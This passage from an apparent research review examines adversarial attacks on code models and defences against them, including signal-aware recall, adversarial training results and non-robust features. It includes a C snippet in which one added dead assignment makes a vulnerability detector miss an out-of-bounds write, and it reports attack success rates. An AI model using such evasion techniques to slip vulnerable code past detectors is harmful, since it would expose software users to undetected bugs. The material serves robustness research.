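In method naming, it's hard to say which clues a model ought to use. Vulnerability detection is clearer, because a function is vulnerable only if it contains the bug. *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (Suneja, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) used delta debugging to test whether vulnerability detectors need the bug to be there to flag a function.

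They started with functions that a model had correctly flagged as vulnerable. They kept deleting code while the function still compiled and the model still flagged it, and rejected any deletion that created a new bug. Then they checked whether the original bug was still there, mostly with Infer, a tool that analyses code without running it.

Ordinary recall is the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags. Let *TP* be the number it flags, *FN* the number it misses, and *TP′* the number it flags whose reduced version still contains the bug. Signal-aware Recall (SAR) counts only the last group as successes:

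$$\text{Recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} \qquad\qquad \text{SAR} = \frac{TP'}{TP + FN}$$

Suppose the model flags 95 of 100 vulnerable functions. If the bug is still present after the deletions in 60 of those 95, recall is 95% and SAR is 60%. For the other 35, the model still predicted "vulnerable" after the deletions had removed the bug.

Suneja and colleagues tested a convolutional network (CNN), which treats code like an image, a recurrent network (RNN) and a graph neural network (GNN). Two of their three datasets, s-bAbI and Juliet, contain artificial examples, and the third comes from real GitHub projects. The last column below is SAR divided by recall, or the share of correct detections in which the bug survived.

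| Dataset | Model | Recall | SAR | Bug survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s-bAbI | CNN | 95.4% | 58.4% | 61% |
| s-bAbI | RNN | 95.9% | 59.6% | 62% |
| s-bAbI | GNN | 99.7% | 62.7% | 63% |
| Juliet | CNN | 99.9% | 77.0% | 77% |
| Juliet | RNN | 98.6% | 76.0% | 77% |
| Juliet | GNN | 99.9% | 76.8% | 77% |
| GitHub | CNN | 54.9% | 46.2% | 84% |
| GitHub | RNN | 61.8% | 52.4% | 85% |
| GitHub | GNN | 69.8% | 60.8% | 87% |

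The last column varied greatly by dataset but hardly at all by architecture. On the artificial datasets, all three models also tended to flag the same functions. This suggests that they picked up the same quirks of the data, even though they take in code in very different ways. The GitHub models had higher shares but still weren't good detectors, since none was more than 60% accurate.

The CNN and the RNN received code in which Suneja and colleagues had replaced variable and function names with placeholders such as `Var` and `Func`. The GNN received the real names and got almost the same results. So hiding names from a model may protect it from renaming, but it doesn't make the model rely on the bug.

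This helps an attacker. For example, a GNN with an F1 of 99 on s-bAbI correctly flagged the C code below when the marked line was absent.

```c
int a = 93;
char arr[55];
arr[a] = 'X';
a = 43;        // added line
return 0;
```

The third line writes past the end of the array. The added line changes `a` after that write and has no effect, but it made the model answer "not buggy".

SAR is hard to interpret. Suneja and colleagues call it an upper bound, because further deletions might have removed the bug from more of the functions. But SAR could also be too low. Suppose a model can detect the bug, but an irrelevant clue is also enough to make it answer "vulnerable". If the deletions happen to keep the clue but remove the bug, SAR counts that detection as a failure. A model with only two possible answers must also classify even a tiny fragment, and "vulnerable" may just be its default. A naming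 model that still picks the right name out of hundreds of thousands is much less likely to be doing so by default.

### Do short patterns predict adversarial programs?

*Demystifying What Code Summarization Models Learned* (Wang and Wang, 2023) looks for what the reduced programs for one label have in common. Its tool, PATIC, first removes every statement that code2vec or code2seq doesn't need for its prediction. It makes small changes to the remaining code, which the paper calls a seed, and keeps the versions that still get the same prediction. Then it builds full programs around these versions by adding unrelated statements. Finally, it writes a grammar that describes the programs for which the prediction stayed the same.

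Seeds averaged 15.59 tokens, and most had fewer than two statements. In one example, code2seq correctly named two methods `saveBitmapToFile`. Both methods call `compress`, which converts the bitmap for saving, but neither seed includes that call. The seeds contain log or display messages and a command that closes a file. The parameters also mattered, since changing the class name `Bitmap` to `Image` changed both predictions.

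Code2seq's predictions also depended on how the program used a piece of text. In one modified seed, it predicted `saveBitmapToFile` only if the program passed the message "save to file succeeded" to another method, and assigning the message to a variable instead changed the prediction. So the model relies on particular words combined with the structure right around them, and an attack can change its prediction by changing either.

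Wang and Wang tested this by targeting the seeds with four kinds of meaning-preserving changes. They report finding an adversarial program for every method that a model had named correctly in three Java test sets. Each program's syntax tree was at most two edits from the original's, and they report needing far fewer attempts than earlier attacks.

If that holds up, seeds are very good places to attack, but the rest of the program isn't necessarily safe. PATIC could surround a seed with code unrelated to the method's purpose, and the prediction often stayed the same. However, that code wasn't meant to fool the model, while Yefet and colleagues chose the names of their unused variables to do so.

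### Does attention mark the weak places?

Models with attention give each token or path a weight, and these weights seem to show how much each one affects the prediction. To test this, Rabin and colleagues compared the tokens left in each reduced program with the same number of highest-attention tokens from the original. The two sets overlapped by 64% on average for code2vec, 73% for code2seq and 86% for the transformer.

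The reduced programs had two to five times fewer tokens than the originals, so choosing tokens at random would have matched roughly 20% to 50% of them. Choosing by attention did better, but for code2vec it still missed more than a third of the tokens that SIVAND kept. The transformer's overlap may be inflated because, in the variable-misuse task, SIVAND had to keep every variable whether or not the model needed it. The overlap may therefore mostly show that the transformer attends to variables.

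Even a perfect match wouldn't show that an attack would do the most damage where attention is highest. A new declaration has no attention weight until the attacker adds it. And in Srikant and colleagues' experiments, picking a good word helped the attacker much more than picking a good place, so knowing which places are important has limited value. A direct test would be to attack high-attention and low-attention places with the same search and compare the success rates.

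### Why neuron coverage is a poor guide

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates above some threshold. The idea comes from ordinary software testing, where a test that runs new lines of code may reveal new bugs. Coverage depends heavily on the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes a six-neuron network whose coverage is 67% with a threshold of 0 and 17% with a threshold of 0.75.

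*CoCoFuzzing* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2021) used this measure to choose rewrites for code models. It tries ten kinds of equivalent rewrite on a program, such as renaming a variable or adding an unreachable loop, keeps the one that activates the most new neurons, and repeats this up to three times. The resulting programs lowered the performance of code2vec by 28%, code2seq by 22% and a transformer that writes summaries by 85%.

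These drops show that the rewrites were harmful, but they aren't evidence that coverage was a good way to choose them, because three rewrites chosen at random might have done as much damage. A rewrite can also activate many neurons that have no influence on the answer.

According to the survey by Yang and colleagues, higher coverage doesn't necessarily mean more successful attacks on code models, but the study it cites for this, by Harel-Canada and colleagues, tested only models that classify images or steer cars. Harel-Canada and colleagues modified standard image attacks to also raise coverage, then compared coverage with attack success in 64 experiments. The correlation was strongly positive in only two experiments and negative in 33. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural.

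These results are a good reason to doubt coverage as a guide for attacking code models, but they don't include a test on a code model. Researchers still disagree about the measure in general. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) criticizes a newer version that accounts for layers and the distribution of activations.

### The study that found code models robust

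The survey by Yang and colleagues also reports conflicting results from different methods. Attribution studies, which estimate how much each part of the input contributes to an answer, find that code models are sensitive to equivalent rewrites, as do studies of attention and of cause and effect. One probing study found the opposite, and the survey marks it as contrary to the mainstream.

The conflict is smaller than the survey suggests. The causal evidence comes from a single paper, which the survey also counts as attribution evidence. Troshin and Chirkova's paper, which the survey lists under attention, is a probing study, so both sides include probing work. The study that found robustness, *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned* (Ahmed, Yu and colleagues, 2023), explicitly avoids probing.

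In a probing study, researchers train a small classifier to recover some property of a program from a model's internal vectors. *DeepCodeProbe* (2024) tested small models trained on syntax trees and similar inputs for grammatical structure. The classifier recovered it with less than 15% accuracy for one summarisation model and 28% to 42% for another, compared with over 80% for large language models in other studies. A low score may mean that the model couldn't learn the grammar, or that its task didn't require all of it. Even a high score would show only that the vectors contain the information, not that the model uses it.

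Ahmed and colleagues instead hid the comparison operator in a condition such as `if (a == b)` and had CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT fill it in, since both models had learned to fill in hidden tokens during pre-training. In a block swap, they exchanged the two branches of the `if` statement, so the correct operator changed from `==` to `!=`. In an operand swap, they exchanged the two sides of the comparison, so `<=` became `>=`. They also tested RoBERTa, a model trained on ordinary English.

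| Rewrite | Model | Right on original | Right on rewritten | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block swap | RoBERTa | 48.1% | 29.0% | 1.9% |
| Block swap | CodeBERT | 84.6% | 63.7% | 59.0% |
| Block swap | GraphCodeBERT | 88.0% | 68.3% | 65.2% |
| Operand swap | RoBERTa | 52.6% | 13.0% | 10.4% |
| Operand swap | CodeBERT | 93.5% | 88.0% | 86.8% |
| Operand swap | GraphCodeBERT | 95.3% | 92.1% | 90.7% |

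The last column is the best evidence that the code models used the surrounding code to work out which operator fit, rather than relying only on which operators are common. A model that always repeated the usual operator would score zero in that column, and RoBERTa scored close to zero on the block swap. On the same swap, GraphCodeBERT got both versions right 53% of the time even when neither condition appeared in its training data.

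But the same table can also support the conclusion that the models are vulnerable. After a block swap, GraphCodeBERT was wrong on about 26% of the programs it had got right before, and CodeBERT on about 30%. These would count as success rates in an attack paper, and here they come from one fixed rewrite without any search. Ahmed and colleagues call the models robust because they did much better than guessing, which never got more than 38% right in 1,000 simulations. In attack studies, a model is vulnerable if its right answers become wrong.

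The tasks also differ, because an attack usually tests whether the answer stays the same, while here the right answer changes with the program. The operator depends mostly on the code just after it, and variable names give little information about it. When Ahmed and colleagues renamed the local variables to `var1`, `var2` and so on, GraphCodeBERT's score for getting both versions right fell only from 65.2% to 64.6% on the block swap and from about 90% to 86% on the operand swap. They didn't search for harmful names, but such names would have had less influence here than in a task like summarisation, where names are good evidence.

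A third possible explanation is that a model's internal vectors keep information that its final answer ignores. Suppose a vector contains just two numbers, *m* for what the code does and *c* for what its names suggest. A vulnerability detector trained on these vectors computes

$$s = 0.5m + 2c$$

and answers "vulnerable" if *s* is positive. A vulnerable program with *m* = 1 and *c* = 1 gets a score of 2.5. If an attacker renames a variable so that *c* becomes −1, the score falls to −1.5 and the detector answers "safe". A probe that reads only *m* would get 1 both times, so it would find the model perfectly robust to an attack that had just succeeded.

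Ahmed and colleagues also measured how far each rewrite moved the vector that represents the whole program. They compared a correct block swap with one that exchanged the branches but left the operator unchanged, which changes what the program does. The incorrect swap looks more like the original, but the correct one moved the vector 28% less for CodeBERT and 16% less for GraphCodeBERT. So the vectors reflect some of the program's meaning, though they still move when only its form changes. This experiment used the pre-trained models, while the attacks on CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT in earlier sections targeted versions fine-tuned for a particular task. It therefore doesn't show how much of that meaning survives fine-tuning, or whether the final classifier uses it.

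## Which adversarial programs can a model learn to resist?

The obvious way to help a model resist adversarial programs is to train it on them with the correct answers. In Ramakrishnan and colleagues' experiments, this helped seq2seq far more than code2seq, so researchers have to test both how much an attack reduces a model's performance and how much of that loss training recovers.

### Three tests of what a model has learned

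Suppose a model predicts the wrong name for a sorting method whenever the method contains a variable named `ttypes`. Its developers rename variables to `ttypes` in thousands of training programs, keep the correct method names as labels, and retrain the model. They could then test the retrained model in three ways.

A same-change test renames variables to `ttypes` in programs the model hasn't seen. A model that passes has learned more than the answers to particular training programs. An other-change test uses a rewrite that was absent from training, such as adding dead code. A fresh-attack test reruns the attacker's search on the retrained model, and may show that some other name fools the model even though `ttypes` no longer does.

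The fresh attack matters most for security, because an attacker has no reason to reuse a name that has stopped working. The test on other kinds of changes matters more for everyday use, since programmers rewrite code in many ways without trying to fool a model.

One way to score any of these tests is by the share of the lost performance that training restores. Let *C* be the original model's score on unaltered programs, *A* its score on changed programs, and *A′* the retrained model's score on changed programs. The restored share is

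$$\frac{A' - A}{C - A}$$

If an adversarial change lowers accuracy from 80% to 60% and retraining raises it to 75%, retraining has restored 15 of the 20 lost points, or 75%. This share can mislead without the retrained model's accuracy on unchanged code. If that accuracy is also 75%, the change no longer lowers the model's accuracy, but retraining has made the model 5 points worse on ordinary code.

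### Training on the worst rewrite

Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained seq2seq and code2seq to name methods on two Java and two Python datasets. They compared ordinary training, data augmentation and two forms of adversarial training, one with random new words and the other with new words chosen by gradient. In training, the attacker could make only one change to a program. The table shows F1 on the Python functions from CodeSearchNet, a public collection of code.

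| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| seq2seq, original programs | 28.9 | 36.2 |
| seq2seq, under attack | 16.2 | 32.2 |
| code2seq, under attack | 21.0 | 23.8 |

Under attack, seq2seq gained 16 points and code2seq less than three. Averaged over the four datasets, the gains were about 14 and 6 points.

Part of seq2seq's 16-point gain under attack on the Python data came from getting better at the task in general, since its score on unaltered programs also rose by more than seven points. The attack now removed only 11% of that score, compared with 44% after ordinary training. If it had still removed 44%, seq2seq would have scored only about 20 under attack. So roughly 4 of the 16 points came from better general performance and the other 12 from greater robustness.

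Adversarial training on single changes also improved resistance to combinations of them. On CodeSearchNet Java, F1 under an attack with five changes was 29.7 after adversarial training, compared with 9.8 after ordinary training. However, the training covered all eight transformations, so only their combination was new in the five-change attack.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues conjecture that code2seq learns less than seq2seq because it reads AST paths, and one small edit by the attacker changes many of them. One could test this by training both models only on renamings and comparing variables that appear once with variables that appear many times. If the conjecture is right, code2seq should learn to ignore the renaming of a variable that appears once almost as well as seq2seq does, but fall behind when the variable appears many times.

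Zhang and colleagues' results show that structured input doesn't always make a model harder to repair. Retraining cut MHM's success rate by 41% of its original value on the tree-based ASTNN and by 35% on the LSTM. This is only weak evidence against the conjecture about code2seq because ASTNN, unlike code2seq, doesn't use paths.

This also tested the retrained models against fresh attacks, because MHM chose its names by querying those models. MHM still succeeded on about half of the programs.

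### Does the theory of adversarial training apply to code?

In *Discrete Adversarial Attack to Models of Code* (2023), Gao, Wang and Wang set out to give adversarial training on code a theoretical foundation. They report that their version of the training made every model they tested more robust to both earlier attacks and their own stronger one.

For images, the usual justification is Danskin's theorem, which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) applies to adversarial training. The trainer wants to reduce the loss on the worst version of each input,

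$$f(w) = \max_{x' \in E(x)} L(w, x', y)$$

but the worst version can change whenever the weights *w* change, so it isn't obvious which gradient to follow. According to the theorem, the trainer can find the worst version *x\** for the current weights and then treat it as fixed:

$$\nabla f(w) = \nabla_w L(w, x^*, y)$$

This holds if *x\** is the only worst version and the loss changes smoothly with the weights.

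The theorem applies to code even though programs are discrete, because the gradient is with respect to the weights, which are continuous. The argument is simpler for a finite set of programs. If *x\** has a strictly higher loss than every other program in the set, it will still have the highest loss after a small enough change to the weights. Near the current weights, *f* therefore equals the loss on *x\**, so the two have the same gradient.

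Finding *x\** is the harder condition to meet. Suppose a program has two equivalent versions, A and B, and the model has a single weight *w*. The loss is *w*² on A and (*w* − 2)² on B. Training starts at *w* = 0.5 and takes a step of 0.1 times the gradient.

| | Start, *w* = 0.5 | After training on B, *w* = 0.8 | After training on A, *w* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on A | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
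| Loss on B | 2.25 | 1.44 | 2.56 |
| Worst loss | 2.25 | 1.44 | 2.56 |

B is the worst version, and training on it lowers the worst loss from 2.25 to 1.44. If the search misses B and returns A, a similar training step on A makes the model more vulnerable.

Misses must be common with real programs, because the shortcuts that make the search feasible often lead to a program other than the worst one. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) makes the same point about images. The theorem doesn't strictly apply when the search is inexact, but adversarial training usually still works well, at least against the kind of change used in training.

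Even with a perfect search, the theorem's guarantee covers only the training programs and the rewrites in *E*(*x*), so experiments are needed to show how far the resistance extends to new programs or other kinds of change.

### Does training on one change help with another?

In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme (2023) ran the other-change test on a large scale. They fine-tuned six pre-trained transformers, including CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and PLBART, to predict whether a C or C++ function contains a vulnerability. They used a dataset from the CodeXGLUE benchmark, drawn from two open-source projects, and the VulDeePecker dataset, drawn from two public vulnerability databases.

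The researchers used 11 transformations. Some renamed or reordered a function's parameters, and others inserted dead code, comments or a call to an extra function. The eleventh applied one of the other ten at random to each function. For each transformation, they retrained every model on a transformed copy of the training set and tested it on all 11 transformed test sets. Each combination of model and dataset therefore gave 11 results where the training and test transformations matched and 110 where they differed.

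The table shows the average change from the original model's score on unaltered code, in percentage points of accuracy for CodeXGLUE and in F1 points for VulDeePecker.

| Training programs | Test programs | CodeXGLUE | VulDeePecker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Transformed | −2.5 | −4.3 |
| Transformed | Transformed in the same way | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| Transformed | Transformed in a different way | −3.2 | −5.9 |

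Training a model on the same change it was tested on recovered an average of 69.0% of the lost performance on CodeXGLUE and 66.2% on VulDeePecker. Training on a different change gave worse results on average than no special training.

Risse and Böhme put the extra loss at 30.2% and 77.5%. The second figure is an average of six percentages and is inflated by CoTexT, whose loss more than tripled, from 0.6 points to 2.0. Comparing the averages in the table gives 37% instead. Two of the six models, GraphCodeBERT and VulBERTa, even did slightly better on VulDeePecker after training on a different change.

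The extra loss may also have little to do with the new change. The retrained models were trained only on transformed functions, so they may have become less accurate on ordinary ones. An additional analysis supports this. The retrained models' scores dropped from unaltered to changed code by about as much as those of models with ordinary training. So training on one change seems to have left the models about as sensitive to the others as before. On CodeXGLUE, retraining would then have lowered accuracy on unaltered code by somewhat less than one percentage point.

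Risse and Böhme conclude that the models overfit to features that the training transformation introduced. But the models may not have used those features to detect vulnerabilities. Most of the transformations changed safe and vulnerable functions in the same way, and a comment that appears in every function can't help a model tell them apart. A simpler explanation is that each model learned to ignore only the particular change it was trained on.

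### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that training on single transformations helped models resist sequences of five, while Risse and Böhme found that training on one transformation didn't help against a different one. The results are compatible because every transformation in the sequences of five had also appeared in training. Neither shows that a model can learn the general rule that equivalent programs should get the same answer.

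The training methods also differed. Ramakrishnan and colleagues kept the original programs in the training data and let the attacker choose among eight transformations. Risse and Böhme replaced every training function with a transformed version and used one transformation at a time, except in the random mixture. They also didn't search for harmful words, so their models were never trained on the worst case.

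In an experiment that falls between the two designs, Risse and Böhme trained each model on a random mixture of nine transformations and tested it on the tenth. This restored more of the lost accuracy than training on a single different transformation, but less than training on the tested one. Variety in the training data therefore seems to help with a transformation the model hasn't seen. However, the unseen transformation was often similar to one in the training mixture, since two of the ten add comments and two rename identifiers.

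The task may also matter. A method-naming model that ignores one misleading word can usually find other clues in the body. The vulnerability detectors had weaker clues to use. Their accuracy on CodeXGLUE was only 63% to 69%, when always answering "safe" would give 54%. The labels were also poor. Risse and Böhme checked 100 functions labelled vulnerable, found no vulnerability in 23, and couldn't decide on another nine.

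### Learning what not to ignore

A model can resist every equivalent rewrite by ignoring most of the program, so training for robustness could make it miss a change that matters. To test whether vulnerability detectors notice such changes, Risse and Böhme built VulnPatchPairs, a dataset of 13,100 vulnerable functions, each paired with its patched version.

The six detectors averaged 43.4% accuracy on these pairs after ordinary training. Ignoring small edits can't fully explain this, because a model that gives both members of a pair the same answer scores exactly 50%. To score lower, the models must have labeled both members wrong more often than they labeled both right. CodeBERT scored only 29.4%, which suggests that something in the data led it to the wrong answers, but the study doesn't identify what.

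Training on the pairs themselves raised the average to 59.8%, but those models scored 55.9% on the usual test set, compared with 65.7% after ordinary training. The problem therefore extends beyond equivalent programs, since the models learned the kind of comparison they practised but had trouble with a closely related one.

None of the detectors in this experiment had trained on equivalent rewrites. Testing models on the pairs before and after adversarial training could show whether learning to ignore harmless edits also makes them more likely to miss important ones.

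### When the clue is gone

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Code Pre-trained Models*, trained four models to resist attacks based on the structure of code. Only one of their attacks clearly preserves the code's semantics. It replaces the function's name with a random word, so a function that returns the larger of two numbers might be renamed from `max` to `sum`.

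The training added the loss on the changed programs to the loss on the originals. It did not search for the worst name, so it is closer to data augmentation than to adversarial training. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure how closely a model's output matches a reference text. The translation scores are averaged over Java to C# and C# to Java, and the summarisation scores are averaged over six languages.

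| Task and model | Original programs | Renamed functions | Renamed functions, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, PLBART | 80.69 | 60.05 | 81.21 |
| Translation, CodeT5 | 81.95 | 78.08 | 82.12 |
| Summarisation, PLBART | 18.32 | 13.85 | 16.34 |
| Summarisation, CodeT5 | 19.55 | 14.84 | 18.00 |

PLBART lost more than 20 points in translation and recovered all of them. In summarisation, it lost fewer than five points and recovered only 56% of that loss. The most damaging change was therefore also the easiest to learn, and the same renaming was harder to overcome in summarisation than in translation.

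This is probably because the tasks use the function's name differently. A model translating a function can copy whatever name it finds, but a model summarising one would normally use the name as a strong hint about what the function does. Without that hint, it has to work from the body. Training can teach a model not to rely on the name, but it can't restore the information the name carried, so some loss of performance under renaming may be unavoidable, even for a perfectly trained model.

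The summarisation figures are less certain because renaming lowered the scores in five languages but hardly changed them in Java, where GraphCodeBERT scored 18.72 both before and after. The attack may not have worked properly on Java code.

The other attacks in the study delete part of the syntax tree or list its tokens in a new order. Deleting code can change the correct output, and the reordered tokens no longer form a program. Training also helped against these attacks. With the tokens in depth-first order, which follows each branch of the tree to its end before starting the next, CodeT5's translation score rose from 8.70 to 46.94.

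Chen and colleagues also trained models on one ordering and tested them on the other, but the results are hard to believe. After training on breadth-first order, which goes through the tree level by level, CodeT5 scored 67.55 on depth-first order, 20 points higher than the model trained on depth-first order itself. In 13 of the 16 comparisons, models scored higher when they had not trained on the ordering being tested. This is difficult to explain unless the two experiments used different settings, so it isn't good evidence that resistance carries over from one change to another.

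### Which examples are worth training on?

Developers can generate far more equivalent programs than they can train on, so they have to choose. Adversarial training chooses the programs with the highest loss, and a search that is better at finding them should give better training examples. Consistent with this, Srikant and colleagues report that models trained against their attack, which optimises both where to change the program and which word to put there, became more robust than models trained against the earlier gradient attack.

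The number of examples matters too. When Chen and colleagues increased the share of changed programs in training from 40% to 100%, CodeT5 and UniXcoder scored slightly higher under attack, by at most 1.4 BLEU points for summarising Ruby code and three percentage points for defect detection.

Choosing rewrites by loss is risky when labels are unreliable and developers rank the rewrites of all their programs together, keeping, say, the top tenth. A mislabelled function has a high loss when the model classifies it correctly, so this selection would favour mislabelled functions. With labels as poor as those in CodeXGLUE, the model could end up training mostly on mislabelled code. Picking the highest-loss rewrite within each program does no special harm, because every rewrite of a program has the same label.

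A high loss also doesn't show how hard an example is to learn. PLBART's results on renamed functions suggest that a change can badly hurt a model's performance and still be easy to learn. A better measure would count the training passes a model needs before it handles a kind of change correctly, and record whether it later forgets. Developers could use this measure to rank changes by difficulty and build a curriculum, a planned order of examples that usually runs from easy to hard. For instance, a model might train first on single renamings and then on combinations of five changes.

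None of the experiments described here ranks renaming, insertion and restructuring by how long a model takes to learn them, or compares a curriculum with a random order. Risse and Böhme collected much of the data for such a ranking, because they tested their models after each of ten epochs. But their averages use only the best epoch, so they show how much accuracy training restored, not how quickly.

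*Robustness of AI Models in Software Vulnerability Detection* (Gonçalves, 2025) examines a simpler property, how similar the adversarial program is to the original. The thesis used LLaMA 3.2, a small general-purpose language model. Programs that differed more in syntax were more likely to mislead the detector, and fine-tuning on adversarial programs restored accuracy under attack to about its level on clean code. The similarity result is consistent with the finding that combined changes do more damage, but it concerns how easily programs fool a model, not how easily a model learns to resist them.

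### What resistance costs on ordinary code

In most of these experiments, making a model more robust seems to reduce its clean accuracy only slightly. Yefet and colleagues found that some defences greatly reduced the success of their attack while lowering clean accuracy by about 2% in relative terms, for example from 50% to 49%. Ramakrishnan and colleagues' seq2seq model even became more accurate on unaltered Python functions, perhaps because the rewritten programs also served as extra training data.

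This may depend on keeping the original programs in the training set. Risse and Böhme's models, which saw no original functions, apparently did slightly worse on unaltered code. Chen and colleagues kept the originals, but their main results include no scores on unaltered code after training, so the recovery they report may have come with worse performance on that code.

### Renaming, insertion and restructuring

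Models can learn to resist renaming, even when the new names are chosen by a different method from the one used in training. Risse and Böhme point to two earlier studies in which robustness improved this way. Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained on gradient-chosen names and tested on random ones, and Yang and colleagues trained on ALERT's names and tested on MHM's. But the resistance is far from complete, as Zhang and colleagues' repeated searches show. Risse and Böhme's own experiment adds little evidence, because random renaming lowered the scores of models not trained on renamed code by only about one percentage point, which left almost no loss for training to recover.

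The best evidence that a model can learn to resist inserted code comes from seq2seq on the CodeSearchNet Python data. After adversarial training, an attacker who could use the most damaging of the eight transformations lowered F1 by only four points. So print statements, dead code and try/catch blocks can't have lowered it much more than that on average, even with words chosen to do harm. The same training helped code2seq much less.

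A model that learns to resist one kind of insertion may not resist others. In Risse and Böhme's study, insertions were among the most damaging changes. Adding a function and a call to it turned 1.8% to 18.1% of predictions from right to wrong, depending on the model. Inserting code from the training set as a comment did so for 2.1% to 11.5%. The study's averages pool all pairs of transformations, so they don't show whether a model that has learned to ignore comments also does better with dead code.

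Some evidence suggests that training on names helps a little with other changes. *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension* (2022) presents SPACE, a training method that shifts the embeddings of identifiers but not keywords. The paper tests CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT against the three transformations that had worked best for Ramakrishnan and colleagues, probably all insertions. SPACE reduced the loss in performance by 3.6% for CodeBERT and 4.5% for GraphCodeBERT, while adversarial training that shifted every token usually reduced it by less than 0.5%.

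Researchers have tested restructuring less than any other kind of change in training. Unrolling a loop hardly affected Ramakrishnan and colleagues' models in the first place. Risse and Böhme moved the body of a function into a new function and reordered parameters, but didn't rewrite loops or conditions. Gonçalves's tool can turn `for` loops into `while` loops, as well as rename identifiers and add dead code, but the overall accuracy after fine-tuning doesn't separate the effects of these changes. In Rabin and colleagues' tests, swapping loops changed more than 40% of the predictions of code2vec and code2seq, so training has plenty of room to help. None of these studies trained a model on one kind of restructuring, such as changes to loops, and tested it on another, such as changes to `switch` statements.

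## Why would training produce such a weakness?

Ordinary training rewards a model for being right about the programs in its training set, but never tests whether the model is still right when somebody changes a name in them. A model that relies heavily on names may therefore be doing what its training rewarded.

### The most accurate classifier can be the easiest to fool

Suppose a model must distinguish two equally common kinds of function using two clues. A variable's name indicates the right kind 95% of the time, and the function's structure does so 80% of the time. Within each kind, the clues are independent, so a misleading name doesn't make a misleading structure any more likely.

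Write the name clue *n* and the structure clue *s* as +1 or −1, depending on which kind they point to. The best way to combine independent clues is to add them up, each weighted by its log-odds, which is the logarithm of how many times more often the clue is right than wrong:

$$\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 2.94 \qquad\qquad \ln\frac{0.80}{0.20} \approx 1.39$$

The model answers +1 if 2.94*n* + 1.39*s* is positive and −1 if it is negative.

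| Name | Structure | Score | Probability that +1 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 4.33 | 98.7% |
| +1 | −1 | 1.56 | 82.6% |
| −1 | +1 | −1.56 | 17.4% |
| −1 | −1 | −4.33 | 1.3% |

The classifier always gives the answer that the name suggests, and the structure changes only its confidence. It classifies 95% of ordinary programs correctly, which is the highest accuracy possible with these two clues. But an attacker who can choose the name will always choose one that suggests the wrong answer, which cuts the accuracy to 0%. A classifier that used only structure would be 80% accurate with or without the attacker.

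Adversarial training would lead to the second classifier. If the name has weight *a* and the structure has weight *b*, the attacker always picks a name that points to a wrong answer, which subtracts *a* from the right answer's score. The best value of *a* is then zero, which lowers accuracy on ordinary code by 15 points. *CLAWSAT* (2022) reports a similar trade-off for models that summarise code, with standard training better on ordinary programs and adversarial training better under attack. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since adversarial training improved Ramakrishnan and colleagues' seq2seq model on both ordinary and attacked Python programs.

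The attack does less damage when the code itself gives stronger evidence. With three independent structural clues, each right 80% of the time, the best classifier scores 96.8% on ordinary programs and 51.2% under attack, because the three clues together can now outweigh the name. Renaming should therefore do less harm in tasks where the code makes the answer plain. Consistent with this, Shen and colleagues found that names had a smaller effect on type inference when the surrounding code was enough to determine the type.

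### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, developed this idea into a theory about images. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels *y* of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

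It is robustly useful if it still agrees with the label after the worst change an attacker may make. For images, the attacker may shift each pixel slightly. For code, we can replace those shifts with *E*(*x*), the set of equivalent programs that the attack allows:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\min_{x' \in E(x)} y \cdot f(x')\right] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. In the example above, the name clue has a usefulness of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, and the structure clue has a usefulness of 0.60. Once the attacker picks the names, the name clue's usefulness falls to −1, while the structure clue's stays at 0.60.

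To find out whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues changed each training image very slightly so that an ordinary model put it in the wrong class, then labelled the image with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new model only on these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on untouched images with correct labels.

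| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class determined by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. In the last row, if every dog is labelled "cat", a model that learns what dogs look like will call real dogs cats and score close to zero. The 43.7% must therefore come from patterns in the tiny changes, which people can't see but which also help to classify ordinary images.

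A second experiment used images that kept mainly the features an adversarially trained model uses. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust model, so the weakness depends on the data as well as the training method.

Buckner (2020) reports in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that researchers who doubted these results ended up repeating and extending them. Their meaning is less settled. Buckner asks whether the hidden features are real properties of the objects or artefacts that happen to help with prediction, as a lens flare can. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) compares several ways of training networks and argues that the features are artefacts.

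Non-robust features also can't explain every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit a blind spot in one particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such cases exist and cite adversarial images from which a new model can learn nothing useful.

### Would the experiment work on code?

Nobody seems to have repeated the mislabelling experiment on code. One could rename a variable in each method in the training set until code2vec predicts the wrong method name, use that prediction as the new label, train a second model on the relabelled methods, and test it on ordinary methods.

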